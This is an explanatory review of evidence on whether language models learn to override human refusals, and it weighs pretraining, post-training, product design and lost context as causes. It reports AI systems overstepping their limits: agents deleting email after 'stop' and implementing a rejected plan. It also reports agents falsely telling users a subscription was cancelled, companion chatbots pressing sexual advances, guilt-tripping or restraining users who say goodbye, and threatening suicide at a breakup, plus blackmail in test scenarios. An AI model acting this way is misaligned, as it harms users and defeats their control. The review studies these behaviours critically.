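# Does pretraining text teach language models to override human refusals?

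## What counts as overriding a refusal, and what could cause it?

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use them to build chatbots, role-play companions and agents that can send email, edit files or run code for a user. People refuse these systems by turning down an advance, ending a conversation, rejecting a plan or withdrawing a permission. Sometimes the system carries on anyway. One explanation is that the models learned to do this from novels, scripts and sales dialogue in their training text in which people treat a no as the start of a negotiation.

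A programmer, bretonium (2026), in *Shall i implement it?*, posted a very short example: Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the company Anthropic, asked whether to implement a plan, the user answered "No", and the model went ahead. A refusal, in the sense that matters here, is a person's expressed no in any form. To override it is to continue, act or keep pressing after a refusal that was available to the model. (AI researchers usually say "refusal" when a model turns down a request. "Declining" is a better word for that, and keeps the two apart.)

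The programmer's no was explicit, but he could have refused in other ways. If he had written "let me think about the database first", that would have been a soft or indirect no, which a competent listener understands even though the word "no" is missing. If he had said yes and then, ten minutes later, "actually, stop", he would have withdrawn consent. If he had opened the session with "never change code without my approval", he would have set a standing prohibition, which is an instruction given in advance not to do something, or not to do it without asking.

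People usually refuse indirectly. In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) used conversation analysis, the study of how talk is structured, to argue that a woman should not have to say the word "no" for a man to understand that she is refusing sex. Software agents have a simpler version of this problem. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal agents, models had to cancel subscriptions while the company obstructed them by offering a discount or a pause. The models did not treat "cancel" as a refusal of those offers unless the user had ruled them out beforehand. In 184 of the 440 obstructed episodes that ended without a cancellation, the agent finished by telling the user that the subscription had been cancelled.

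Withdrawn consent is especially difficult to handle because the earlier yes is still in the conversation. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collected public reports of assistants that gave more weight to their picture of a user from earlier exchanges than to the user's current request. Some of the reports concern role-play systems that wrote the user's own character as staying, consenting or coming back after the user had chosen the opposite. An override can also look like compliance. In Yang's experiment with 360 participants, an assistant gave some of them a suspension letter when the instruction was to cancel, and 75% of those participants sent it.

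Acting without permission is easy to confuse with acting against a standing prohibition. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it has already deleted a handful of promotional messages. Emily never said no to this, so the agent did not override a refusal. It took an out-of-authorization action, which is one outside what the user allowed, whether or not it causes harm. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which someone acting for another breaches the assignment by exceeding it, even if nothing is lost. Agents took such actions in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. In matched tasks, they did so about as often when the action was directly harmful (17.9%) as when it was not (20.8%). The 19.2% is not a rate of overrides, since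 a run could count without anyone having said no.

In all these cases the person refusing is the model's own user, but a model can also help its user override somebody else's refusal. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six conversational systems to write first-person messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a partner or sharing intimate images. They varied how strongly the target had resisted, from implicit discomfort through soft and explicit refusal to defensive steps like blocking, and whether the target had consented and later withdrawn consent. Four of the six systems declined fewer than 1% of 1,600 prompts. Training a model to follow its user more closely might fix the coding model, which obeyed its user too little when it went ahead after "No", but it might make the abuse problem worse, because a model that writes such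 a message is already obeying its user too readily.

### From training text to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers take a very large body of text, mostly web pages along with books, papers and code, and adjust the model so that it gets better at predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the objective in one line:

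$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta}(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

D is the collection of texts, and d is one text of n tokens. The token at position i is w_i, and the tokens before it are w_1 to w_{i-1}. The model's adjustable numbers are θ. Training adjusts θ to make the texts in D as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth, kindness or consent. If "but he sat down" often follows "she told him to leave" in the texts, the model scores better by making that continuation likely.

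The model at the end of this stage is a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it on example pairs of an instruction and a good response, and only the response counts towards the score. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*). They may also add reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for results such as a correct answer, or use it in place of these steps.

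The system prompt, which involves no training, is text that a product's developer places before the conversation, often where the user does not see it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. A user's refusal may therefore conflict with a developer's instruction that the user has never read.

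A model that predicts people ignoring refusals will not necessarily ignore them itself. Chan and colleagues make a related point about reasoning. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that produces a wrong answer may just be predicting the textbook well. Similarly, a base model that has a character ignore a no in a seduction scene may only be predicting the genre accurately.

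Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and the base model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. This isn't evidence that the model itself sabotages colleagues. On their account, post-training selects and refines the Assistant, one of many characters the model can produce, and users mostly interact with that character. Ignored refusals in fiction could therefore explain a coding agent's behavior only if they shaped the Assistant, and not just the villains and suitors.

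Adding harmful text to pretraining can also make a model less harmful after later steering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, whose share ranged from 0 to 25%. Base models trained with more 4chan data produced more toxic output, but they also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers used this representation to steer the models away from toxic output, those trained with a moderate share of 4chan data became less toxic than those trained with none. A bad base model therefore doesn't guarantee a bad assistant, though it is unknown whether text about ignored refusals has a similar effect.

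### Five candidate causes

The first possible cause is that models learn norms from pretraining text. If so, a base model should already continue past human refusals when it writes the assistant's part of a dialogue, and adding pretraining text in which refusals are overridden should make it do so more often. Some of that increase should also remain after post-training. It would count against this explanation if changing the text didn't change the rate, or if base models stopped when refused and only post-trained assistants continued.

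Stories that condemn the man who won't take no for an answer may not teach models to respect refusals. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) further trained models on documents that contained a false claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres, along with repeated warnings that the claim was fabricated. Average belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on chat transcripts flagged as malicious could likewise lead models to adopt the behaviour in them. However, this was further training on narrow sets of documents, and readers of the paper objected that if ordinary pretraining worked the same way, models would struggle to tell that Harry Potter is fiction.

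Another possible cause is misread negation, where the model misunderstands what the user has just said. When Mayne and colleagues put the same documents in the prompt instead of the training data, belief was only 15.3%. The model therefore mostly read the warnings correctly, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A direct test is to ask the model what the user wants. A wrong answer would suggest misreading, as would overrides that occur mostly with awkward wordings and disappear when the user says "stop". If the model describes the refusal accurately and proceeds anyway, the override has another cause.

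A refusal can also get lost when an agent on a long job runs out of space for text and the surrounding software replaces the history with a summary. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary*, using legitimate tasks that always left a permitted way to finish. Agents never broke prohibitions that the summary kept, but violations reached 87% when the summary left them out and a forbidden action was possible. Strictly speaking, the model did not override a refusal in these cases, because the refusal was no longer available to it; the fault is in the software that wrote the summary.

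A prohibition can lose its effect on a model even while it is still in the text. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that one model's compliance with a prohibition fell from 73% at the fifth turn of an ordinary session to 33% at the sixteenth, while its compliance with positive requirements held at 100%. The prohibition was about a trivial formatting matter, so the figures may not apply to a person's refusal. If this effect causes overrides, they should become more common as the session gets longer and less common when someone repeats the refusal. It cannot easily explain why a model would override a refusal in the next turn.

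Post-training might teach a model to carry on despite a refusal if finishing the task is rewarded more than stopping. Overrides should then become more common as reinforcement learning proceeds, and more common in the assistant than in its base model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of a different fault, the tendency of Claude 4 models to blackmail engineers in fictional test scenarios. Training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from unrelated parts of training, or gaps in safety training might have let the model fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it tends towards from pretraining alone.

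They now think gaps in post-training are largely responsible for the misconduct. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it with the rest of the training unchanged, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Their conclusion makes two of the candidate causes hard to separate, because it attributes the behaviour to pretraining text and its persistence to post-training that didn't cover the situation. The same could be true of overrides, but blackmail in a test scenario is different enough from ignoring a refusal that we can't assume the result applies.

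Product design is the remaining possible cause. *Proceed Without Asking*, a blog post by elliotmilco, quotes a passage that the coding agent Claude Code produced as part of its own system prompt. According to the passage, the user is not watching and a question such as "Shall I…?" "will block the work". Such instructions could lead a model to keep going without any influence from fiction. Companion apps earn money from users who stay, and Yang allows that this incentive may contribute to reports of companions that plead against deletion. It may also contribute to the unwanted sexual advances that users of the app Replika have complained about. To test whether a product's instructions cause the overrides, researchers can run the same model with a different system prompt, or with none. The instructions are to blame if the overrides stop, but not if they continue at the same rate.

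### What each kind of evidence can show

Incident reports are the weakest evidence on whether pretraining text is responsible. They often establish little more than that something happened. Under bretonium's post, for example, one commenter asked whether earlier instructions had told the model to implement without asking permission. Reports also don't show how often such incidents happen. Yang's searches of English-language forums and app reviews returned 7,786 candidate records, and 109 reports remained after screening, but the search terms were chosen to find problems.

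Audits of finished models can measure how often a behavior occurs and what changes its frequency. Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks that any agent can run. When Lyu and colleagues changed one phrase to describe an intimate partner instead of a stranger, two otherwise cautious systems complied far more often. But an audit tests everything at once. Lyu and colleagues left out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because they wanted to study the deployed service with its filters and default settings. Their results therefore can't show how much pretraining, post-training and the product each contributed.

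Studies of corpus content address the question more directly, though they don't measure how often models misbehave. They count how often people in the training text refuse and how often the other party presses on, and they check whether the story rewards it. If such scenes turned out to be rare, the case that models absorb norms from the text would be much weaker. Even if they are common, that shows only that a model had the opportunity to learn from them.

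Only experiments that change the training text can show that it has an effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effects of the added text weakened but persisted through post-training. This shows that added text can change a model's behavior, but not how much of an existing model's behavior came from its original training text. The documents were also about AI rather than people refusing things. Nobody appears to have run the corresponding experiment on human refusals, so the claim that models learned to override them from fiction or persuasion dialogue still rests on inference.

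## Do companion chatbots carry on after a user says no?

Companion chatbots, apps in which a language model plays a friend, partner or confidant, sometimes carry on after a user says no. Users have complained of sexual advances that continued after they typed "no" or "stop". When researchers said goodbye to some popular apps, a few of the replies told the user that they could not leave. The researchers measured how often the apps carried on after a goodbye, but nobody appears to have measured how often they do so after a refused advance. The evidence for that comes from reviews, interviews and forum posts.

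### Complaints about Replika

The largest set of complaints is about Replika, a companion app from the company Luka that had more than 10 million registered users in October 2024. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of it from the Google Play Store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed 51,730 that were very short or very long, then used a sentiment classifier to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human annotators rejected 240 of those, leaving 800 for analysis. On a test sample of 500 reviews, the model had agreed well but not perfectly with human readers, so it probably missed some complaints.

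Of the 800 complaints, 177 (22.1%) were about persistence. One reads, "It attempted to have sex with me after I said no several times." (The researchers reworded the reviews so that nobody could trace them with a search engine.) Another user refused indirectly, by mentioning that they were in a relationship, and the chatbot answered that it would tie them up. Not all 177 reviews describe a refusal, because the category covers any persistent behaviour that the user found inappropriate. One user, for example, complained that the chatbot was "constantly requesting sex" but didn't mention having told it to stop.

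Another 85 complaints (10.6%) were about failed attempts to stop or correct the chatbot. Users typed "stop", downvoted its messages, or changed the relationship setting to friend, mentor or sibling. One chose "brother" so that the chatbot would not flirt, but it flirted anyway. A typed "stop" is part of the conversation, so it normally reaches the model. A downvote may only be feedback for later training, and a relationship setting reaches the model only if the app's software passes it on. The "brother" setting may never have reached the model, in which case the flirting was the app's fault and not a result of anything the model learned.

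The two percentages can't be added, because a review could fall into several categories. A further 317 complaints (39.6%) were too vague for the researchers to tell what had happened, and some of those may also describe overrides.

The 22.1% figure is a share of 800 reviews that the researchers had selected because they complained of sexual harassment, so it doesn't measure how often Replika ignores a no. One review may describe a single message or several months of use, and most conversations never lead to a review. Complaints of this kind made up about 0.5% of the full collection of reviews, and 2.97% in the worst month. These low percentages don't show that overrides were rare, since users who welcomed the advances, or never received any, had nothing to refuse. Measuring the actual rate would require finding the conversations in which a user refused and counting how many of them the chatbot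 carried on regardless.

Newer datasets don't supply that count either. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests how well language models can judge the safety of companion conversations, uses one category for sexual conversations that the user enjoyed and for sexual advances that the user refused or asked the chatbot to stop.

The complaints also involve old models. According to its developers, Replika began using OpenAI's GPT-2 in March 2020 and gained access to the larger GPT-3 that June. It stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021, and by August 2021 it ran on a version of GPT-2 that Luka had fine-tuned on user feedback. These models were far weaker than current ones and may often have failed to identify what a "no" referred to.

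For the more recent *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a model play vulnerable users in 1,674 exchanges with Replika. They classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. These replies typically mirrored or normalised what the user had said, for example about self-harm or not eating. That is close to the opposite of overriding a refusal, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often companion chatbots carry on after a user says no.

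### Trying to say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied a milder kind of refusal, a user saying goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since a user can just close the app. Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a newer companion for mental wellbeing. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

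The researchers then tested six real apps, with 200 conversations on each. They started every conversation in a new account or a fresh chat so that nothing carried over from earlier ones. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote the user's messages. After four casual exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's next reply. In their abstract, they call these "real farewells", although no real users took part.

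Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The average without Flourish was 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies.

They also ran an experiment to see whether the tactics work. The 1,161 participants talked for 15 minutes to a companion that ran on GPT-4, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting. The table lists the tactics found in the apps alongside the number of messages participants sent after the reply.

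| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of the 374 manipulative replies | Average messages sent afterwards in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer questions | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% | 3.60 |
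| Physical or coercive restraint | Says or implies that the user can't leave without permission | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the intent to exit | Continues as if the user had not said goodbye | 3.2% | not tested |
| Neutral farewell | Wishes the user well | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

A goodbye turns down further conversation, so it is reasonable to count it as a soft refusal. The experiment supports this. The researchers read 250 conversations in which a participant wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many also answered politely, which suggests they were still trying to leave without being rude.

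It is less clear whether the chatbots overrode the refusal. De Freitas and colleagues describe all the tactics as attempts to "override that intent", which would make the rate 37.4%. But people draw out goodbyes too, and a friend who asks "You're leaving already?" is usually just being friendly. Ignoring the goodbye and using coercive restraint are much closer to an override. In one example of coercive restraint from the apps, the chatbot replied, "*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave* 'No, you're not going.'" About 50 replies used coercive restraint and 12 ignored the goodbye, so together they followed at most 6.2% of goodbyes in the five apps.

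That is the closest thing to an override rate for companion chatbots, but it has limits. The researchers recorded only one reply, so they can't say whether the chatbot would have accepted a second goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, whose creators may have made some of them possessive on purpose. Users could also leave by closing the app, whatever the chatbot said.

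### What users describe

Interviews give more detail about what happens after the first no. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion that began when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers did not specifically recruit people who had tried to leave, and only six of the relationships had ended.

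One woman on Character.AI told her companion to stop when it began making sexual remarks during a pretend dinner. It apologised, then did it again. When she wanted to break up with it because it had become possessive, it threatened suicide. Another user had created the character, based on a figure with a mental illness from a book the woman didn't know. A second woman, on the app Maoxiang, told her companion that she disliked how it steered every topic towards sex. It replied that their relationship had already reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

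Misunderstanding the word "stop" doesn't easily explain these replies, since the first companion apologised for what it had done and the second argued with the objection. Lost context could still explain why the first one started again, since the woman's account doesn't say how many messages came in between.

Companions did not always resist. A Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people instead, and her companion agreed this might be good for her, though it added that she would always have it to come back to. A later farewell conversation with it made her doubt whether she should delete the app.

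Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. Some of them had already posted about their relationships online, and they may be heavier users than most. The participants also chose which parts of their chats to share, and the researchers saw only small portions of the full histories.

Teenagers report similar behaviour. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written, selected from 895,600 posts in 260 communities. One user told a chatbot to stop and, in the researchers' paraphrase, "it openly said that it would continue". Another told the chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, but the sexual language continued. A third described chatbots that forced closeness on the user's character and restrained it, so the user sometimes had to edit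 the chatbot's messages by hand. Some chatbots also acted upset when the user was going to be away, much like those in the farewell test.

These accounts belong to a wider group of 801 posts about chatbots that slipped into romantic, sexual or gendered roles the user did not want. The group also includes chatbots that got a character's body or sexual orientation wrong, so 801 is not a count of overrides. Namvarpour and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini infer ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, and did not verify them. They searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and say their results don't estimate how common these experiences are.

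Refusals are harder to interpret in role-play, because a user whose character says no may want the scene to stop or may only want the character to resist. A model could reasonably continue in the second case, but not when the user steps out of the story to tell it to stop or says that they are a minor.

### Is the business model to blame?

Companies earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when people stay longer, so a company might build a chatbot that carries on after a user says no. In the Replika study, 93 of the 800 complaints (11.6%) were about what Namvarpour and colleagues call a "seductive marketing scheme". The chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation, and the app then asked the user to pay to continue. By the seventh message, one reviewer had received an invitation to look at blurred lingerie pictures, supposedly because the chatbot had missed the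 reviewer.

Sales design is a good explanation for why Replika made so many advances, and the timing of the complaints fits it. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked in December 2022, when erotic selfies became available for male avatars too. (The paper dates the peak to December 2023 in one place, but its data end two months before that.) After Italy's data protection authority banned the app from using Italians' personal data, Luka restricted erotic role-play and the complaints fell sharply.

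None of these changes involved new pretraining text, as far as the timeline shows. But they mostly affected how often the chatbot made advances. With fewer advances to refuse, users will complain less about ignored refusals even if the chatbot is no better at respecting a no. Press coverage may also have influenced what people wrote in their reviews.

Post-training could have played a part too. Luka fine-tuned its model on feedback from its users. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that found these users were mainly young men, and warn that a chatbot optimised for this group's preferences may not suit others. If those users rewarded persistence, the model could have learned it from them rather than from novels. The researchers also list "flawed training data" among the causes of harassment by chatbots, but they could not test this because they only had reviews.

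The differences between apps also point to design. Most large models learn from similar collections of web text, so pretraining alone is unlikely to explain why one app replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes and another to none. Flourish, the app with none, is a public benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose written into its legal form). It was also the only one of the six that didn't sell premium add-ons. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted this result, and they take it as a sign that manipulative farewells are avoidable.

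However, Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in more than its business model. It plays a wellness companion, whereas Character.ai and Talkie offer a wide range of fictional characters. Among the other five apps, business model doesn't predict the rate very well. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates and Chai had the lowest, though all three carried advertising.

The companies would also presumably have chosen different tactics if they had tested these replies and tuned their chatbots to keep people talking. Premature exit and emotional neglect were the most common tactics in the apps, but in the experiment they kept people talking the least. Hinting at something worth staying for worked far better but was only the fourth most common. In another experiment, with 1,137 people, emotional neglect and coercive restraint made participants more inclined to stop using the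 app, while fear of missing out had no such effect.

This looks more like a model improvising the role of a clingy partner than a polished sales technique, but the evidence is weak. The companies may never have tested the replies, and paid strangers may react differently from people who are attached to their companion. De Freitas and colleagues do not identify the cause, but suggest model optimisation, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes.

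Chen and Hiniker are more confident that the apps are designed to keep their users. One participant had an AI boyfriend who picked arguments with her, and making up with him used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. But the researchers worked from interviews and chat excerpts and did not see the companies' instructions to the models, so they could tell that an argument made money but not that anyone had planned it. Some participants had also formed relationships with general assistants. A man whose companion ran on ChatGPT told it that he was tired of studying, and it answered that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A general assistant can evidently sound needy too, although he may have asked for such a character.

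*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested ten general-purpose models outside any companion app. Each model received a description of a companion character and the conversation so far, with no instructions from a companion company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played 1,300 different users, with instructions to pressure the character. Another model judged whether the companion behaved harmfully, for instance by being controlling or manipulative.

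The share of unsafe conversations ranged from 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for the open model Qwen3-32B. Averaged over all ten models, it rose from 9.8% in conversations with one reply to 28.1% in those with seven, although a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to go wrong. A companion can therefore behave badly even when no company is telling it to retain a customer. The test covers 13 kinds of harm, many of them unrelated to refusals, so these figures aren't override rates.

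The result weakens the idea that business design is the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that pretraining is responsible. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, was unsafe in 36.5% of conversations, almost ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna with the same characters and simulated users. The difference could come from the newer model's pretraining text, its post-training or its greater ability. All ten models had been through post-training, so the test can't show how a base model would play the same characters.

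## Do AI agents act after being told no or told to wait?

AI agents sometimes act after a user has told them no or told them to wait. In February 2026 an agent kept deleting a woman's email while she typed "stop", and in March a coding agent implemented a plan its user had just rejected. The damage can be worse than with a companion chatbot, because an agent can delete files or send messages. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents ignore such instructions. The largest test of agents that exceed their permission covers a broader range of behavior, and in more than 90% of the runs where an agent overstepped, it did so before the simulated user had a chance to object.

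### "Shall I implement it?"

In March, bretonium posted a two-line exchange, and he later linked to a record of the whole session. A commenter in a copy of the Hacker News discussion on the site frontpage quotes Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning after the user's answer. The model wrote that the user had said "no" to its question, but interpreted this as an objection to the question itself, meaning "just do it, stop asking". It treated an automatic message from the software, "Your operational mode has changed from plan to build", as confirmation.

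The software was probably OpenCode, a tool that lets a model edit a user's files. Users switch between its Plan and Build modes with the tab key, according to a lesson from the UCSB Library, and a commenter on Hacker News recalled that Plan mode blocks changes to files. The block was therefore off by the time the model acted, but it isn't clear why. Bretonium may have pressed the key, or the software may have switched modes by itself, as another user said it had for them.

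Of the candidate causes, product design fits best, because the software sent the model a message about modes that could pass for permission at about the same time as the refusal. Misread negation fits only partly, since the model registered the "no" but applied it to the wrong thing. The model's reasoning might also be an excuse for something it would have done anyway. Replaying the session without that message would test this.

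Some commenters blamed the user. They argued that a person who wants nothing done can just not reply, so a bare "no" confuses a model that treats every message as containing a task. Bretonium answered that he had decided he didn't want the feature. That seems a good enough reason to say no, and he was answering a yes-or-no question from the model.

Training may have contributed too. One anonymous commenter claimed to have rated responses for a major AI provider, where many real prompts were so garbled that raters had to guess what the user meant. Post-training of that kind could teach a model to look past a user's literal words. Another anonymous commenter argued that pretraining text has very few examples of a user and several programs all sending messages to an agent, so the model may confuse one sender with another. Pretraining would then be partly responsible because it lacks such examples,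 not because novels teach that no means yes. Both explanations are guesses, and nothing in the quoted reasoning suggests that fiction influenced the model.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent started deleting emails without her go-ahead.

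Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog and described her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary.

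Yue believes the first deletions happened because her instruction to wait was lost when the software summarized the conversation, a step called compaction. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Her explanation fits the results Ying and colleagues got when summaries left out a prohibition.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply isn't good evidence for or against the lost-context explanation, because Yue's question had just told the agent about the rule, and models often agree with what users say.

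Compaction can't explain why the agent ignored the later messages, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The screenshots show her messages in the chat, but not whether the software passed them to the model while it was working. If the software held them until the agent had finished, the model couldn't have obeyed them, and the product was at fault. If it did pass them on, this is one of the clearest overrides on record.

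A leftover instruction could also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, someone suggested to Yue that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

### How often agents exceed their permission

The best figures on agents that overstep come from AuthorizationBench, the set of tests that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. For each task they wrote an "authorization contract":

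$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

I is the user's instruction, C lists the outcomes that count as finishing the task, and O lists the actions the user did not authorize. A run counts as out of authorization if the agent takes at least one action in O, whether or not it finishes the task. In one example, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it acts out of authorization by also posting some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

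Most of the 286 tasks are variations on the 44 real cases. For example, Zhang and colleagues moved a case to another setting or changed what might lead the agent to overstep. The permitted route might take more steps than a shortcut, or someone without authority might tell the agent that the action is fine. The simulated environment did not block the forbidden actions, and every task could be completed without them.

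Each task ran in 24 configurations, which combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort (low and high), and three harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and standing instructions. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100.

The overall rate was 19.2%, with results ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Both models ran in the same harness at high reasoning effort, so the difference comes from the models. The test can't show whether it comes from their pretraining, post-training or general ability.

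| Model | Out of authorization, low effort | Out of authorization, high effort | Runs in which the agent asked the user something before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.0% |

The overall rate of overstepping was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. If haste were the main problem, extra reasoning should have reduced overstepping in both models.

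Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in matched tasks with a planted malicious instruction or forged approval (17.6%). Developers may have trained models to be suspicious of planted instructions but not of convenient shortcuts.

The oversteps also evidently clustered, with a given model overstepping repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had carried an independent chance of about one in five, the figure would have been close to 47%.

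The tasks had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns, and Zhang and colleagues built them around situations that had already caused problems. The 19.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

### What happened when agents asked first

Agents acted outside their authorization in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. A model that asks may be more careful, or the task may have made the limit easier to notice.

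These runs also come close to testing whether agents override refusals, because the agents could ask a simulated user, played by another language model with a nearly fixed script. The simulated user replied only when an agent contacted it and never volunteered a warning. If the agent proposed a forbidden action, the user had to refuse briefly. If the agent reported that it had already taken one, the user had to tell it to stop and finish.

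Zhang and colleagues don't report what agents did after such a refusal, but an appendix gives the order of the agents' questions and actions. Agents asked the user something in 2,248 runs and took a forbidden action in 313 of those. In 214 of the 313, every question came after the first forbidden action. So the first forbidden action could have followed a refusal in at most 99 runs, or 4.4% of the runs in which the agent asked anything. The true number is probably lower, since the agent may have asked about something else and never been refused.

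The total number of overrides could be higher than 99, however, because the appendix covers only the first forbidden action. An agent might delete some files, report it, and then delete more after being told to stop. Zhang and colleagues discuss releasing the recorded runs, which would let someone find every refusal and check what the agent did next.

In 1,216 of the 1,315 runs with a forbidden action, the agent took the first such action without having asked the user anything, so it was not overriding a refused proposal. Some instructions or settings may still have contained a standing prohibition. Bretonium's agent is unusual in that it did check with the user.

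### Complaints from real use

Logs of real work contain many complaints about agents that ignored an instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Of the cases that were visibly resolved, developers had to object in 91.49%, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. *Fact Brief* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's review of why coding agents ignore their users, repeats both figures.

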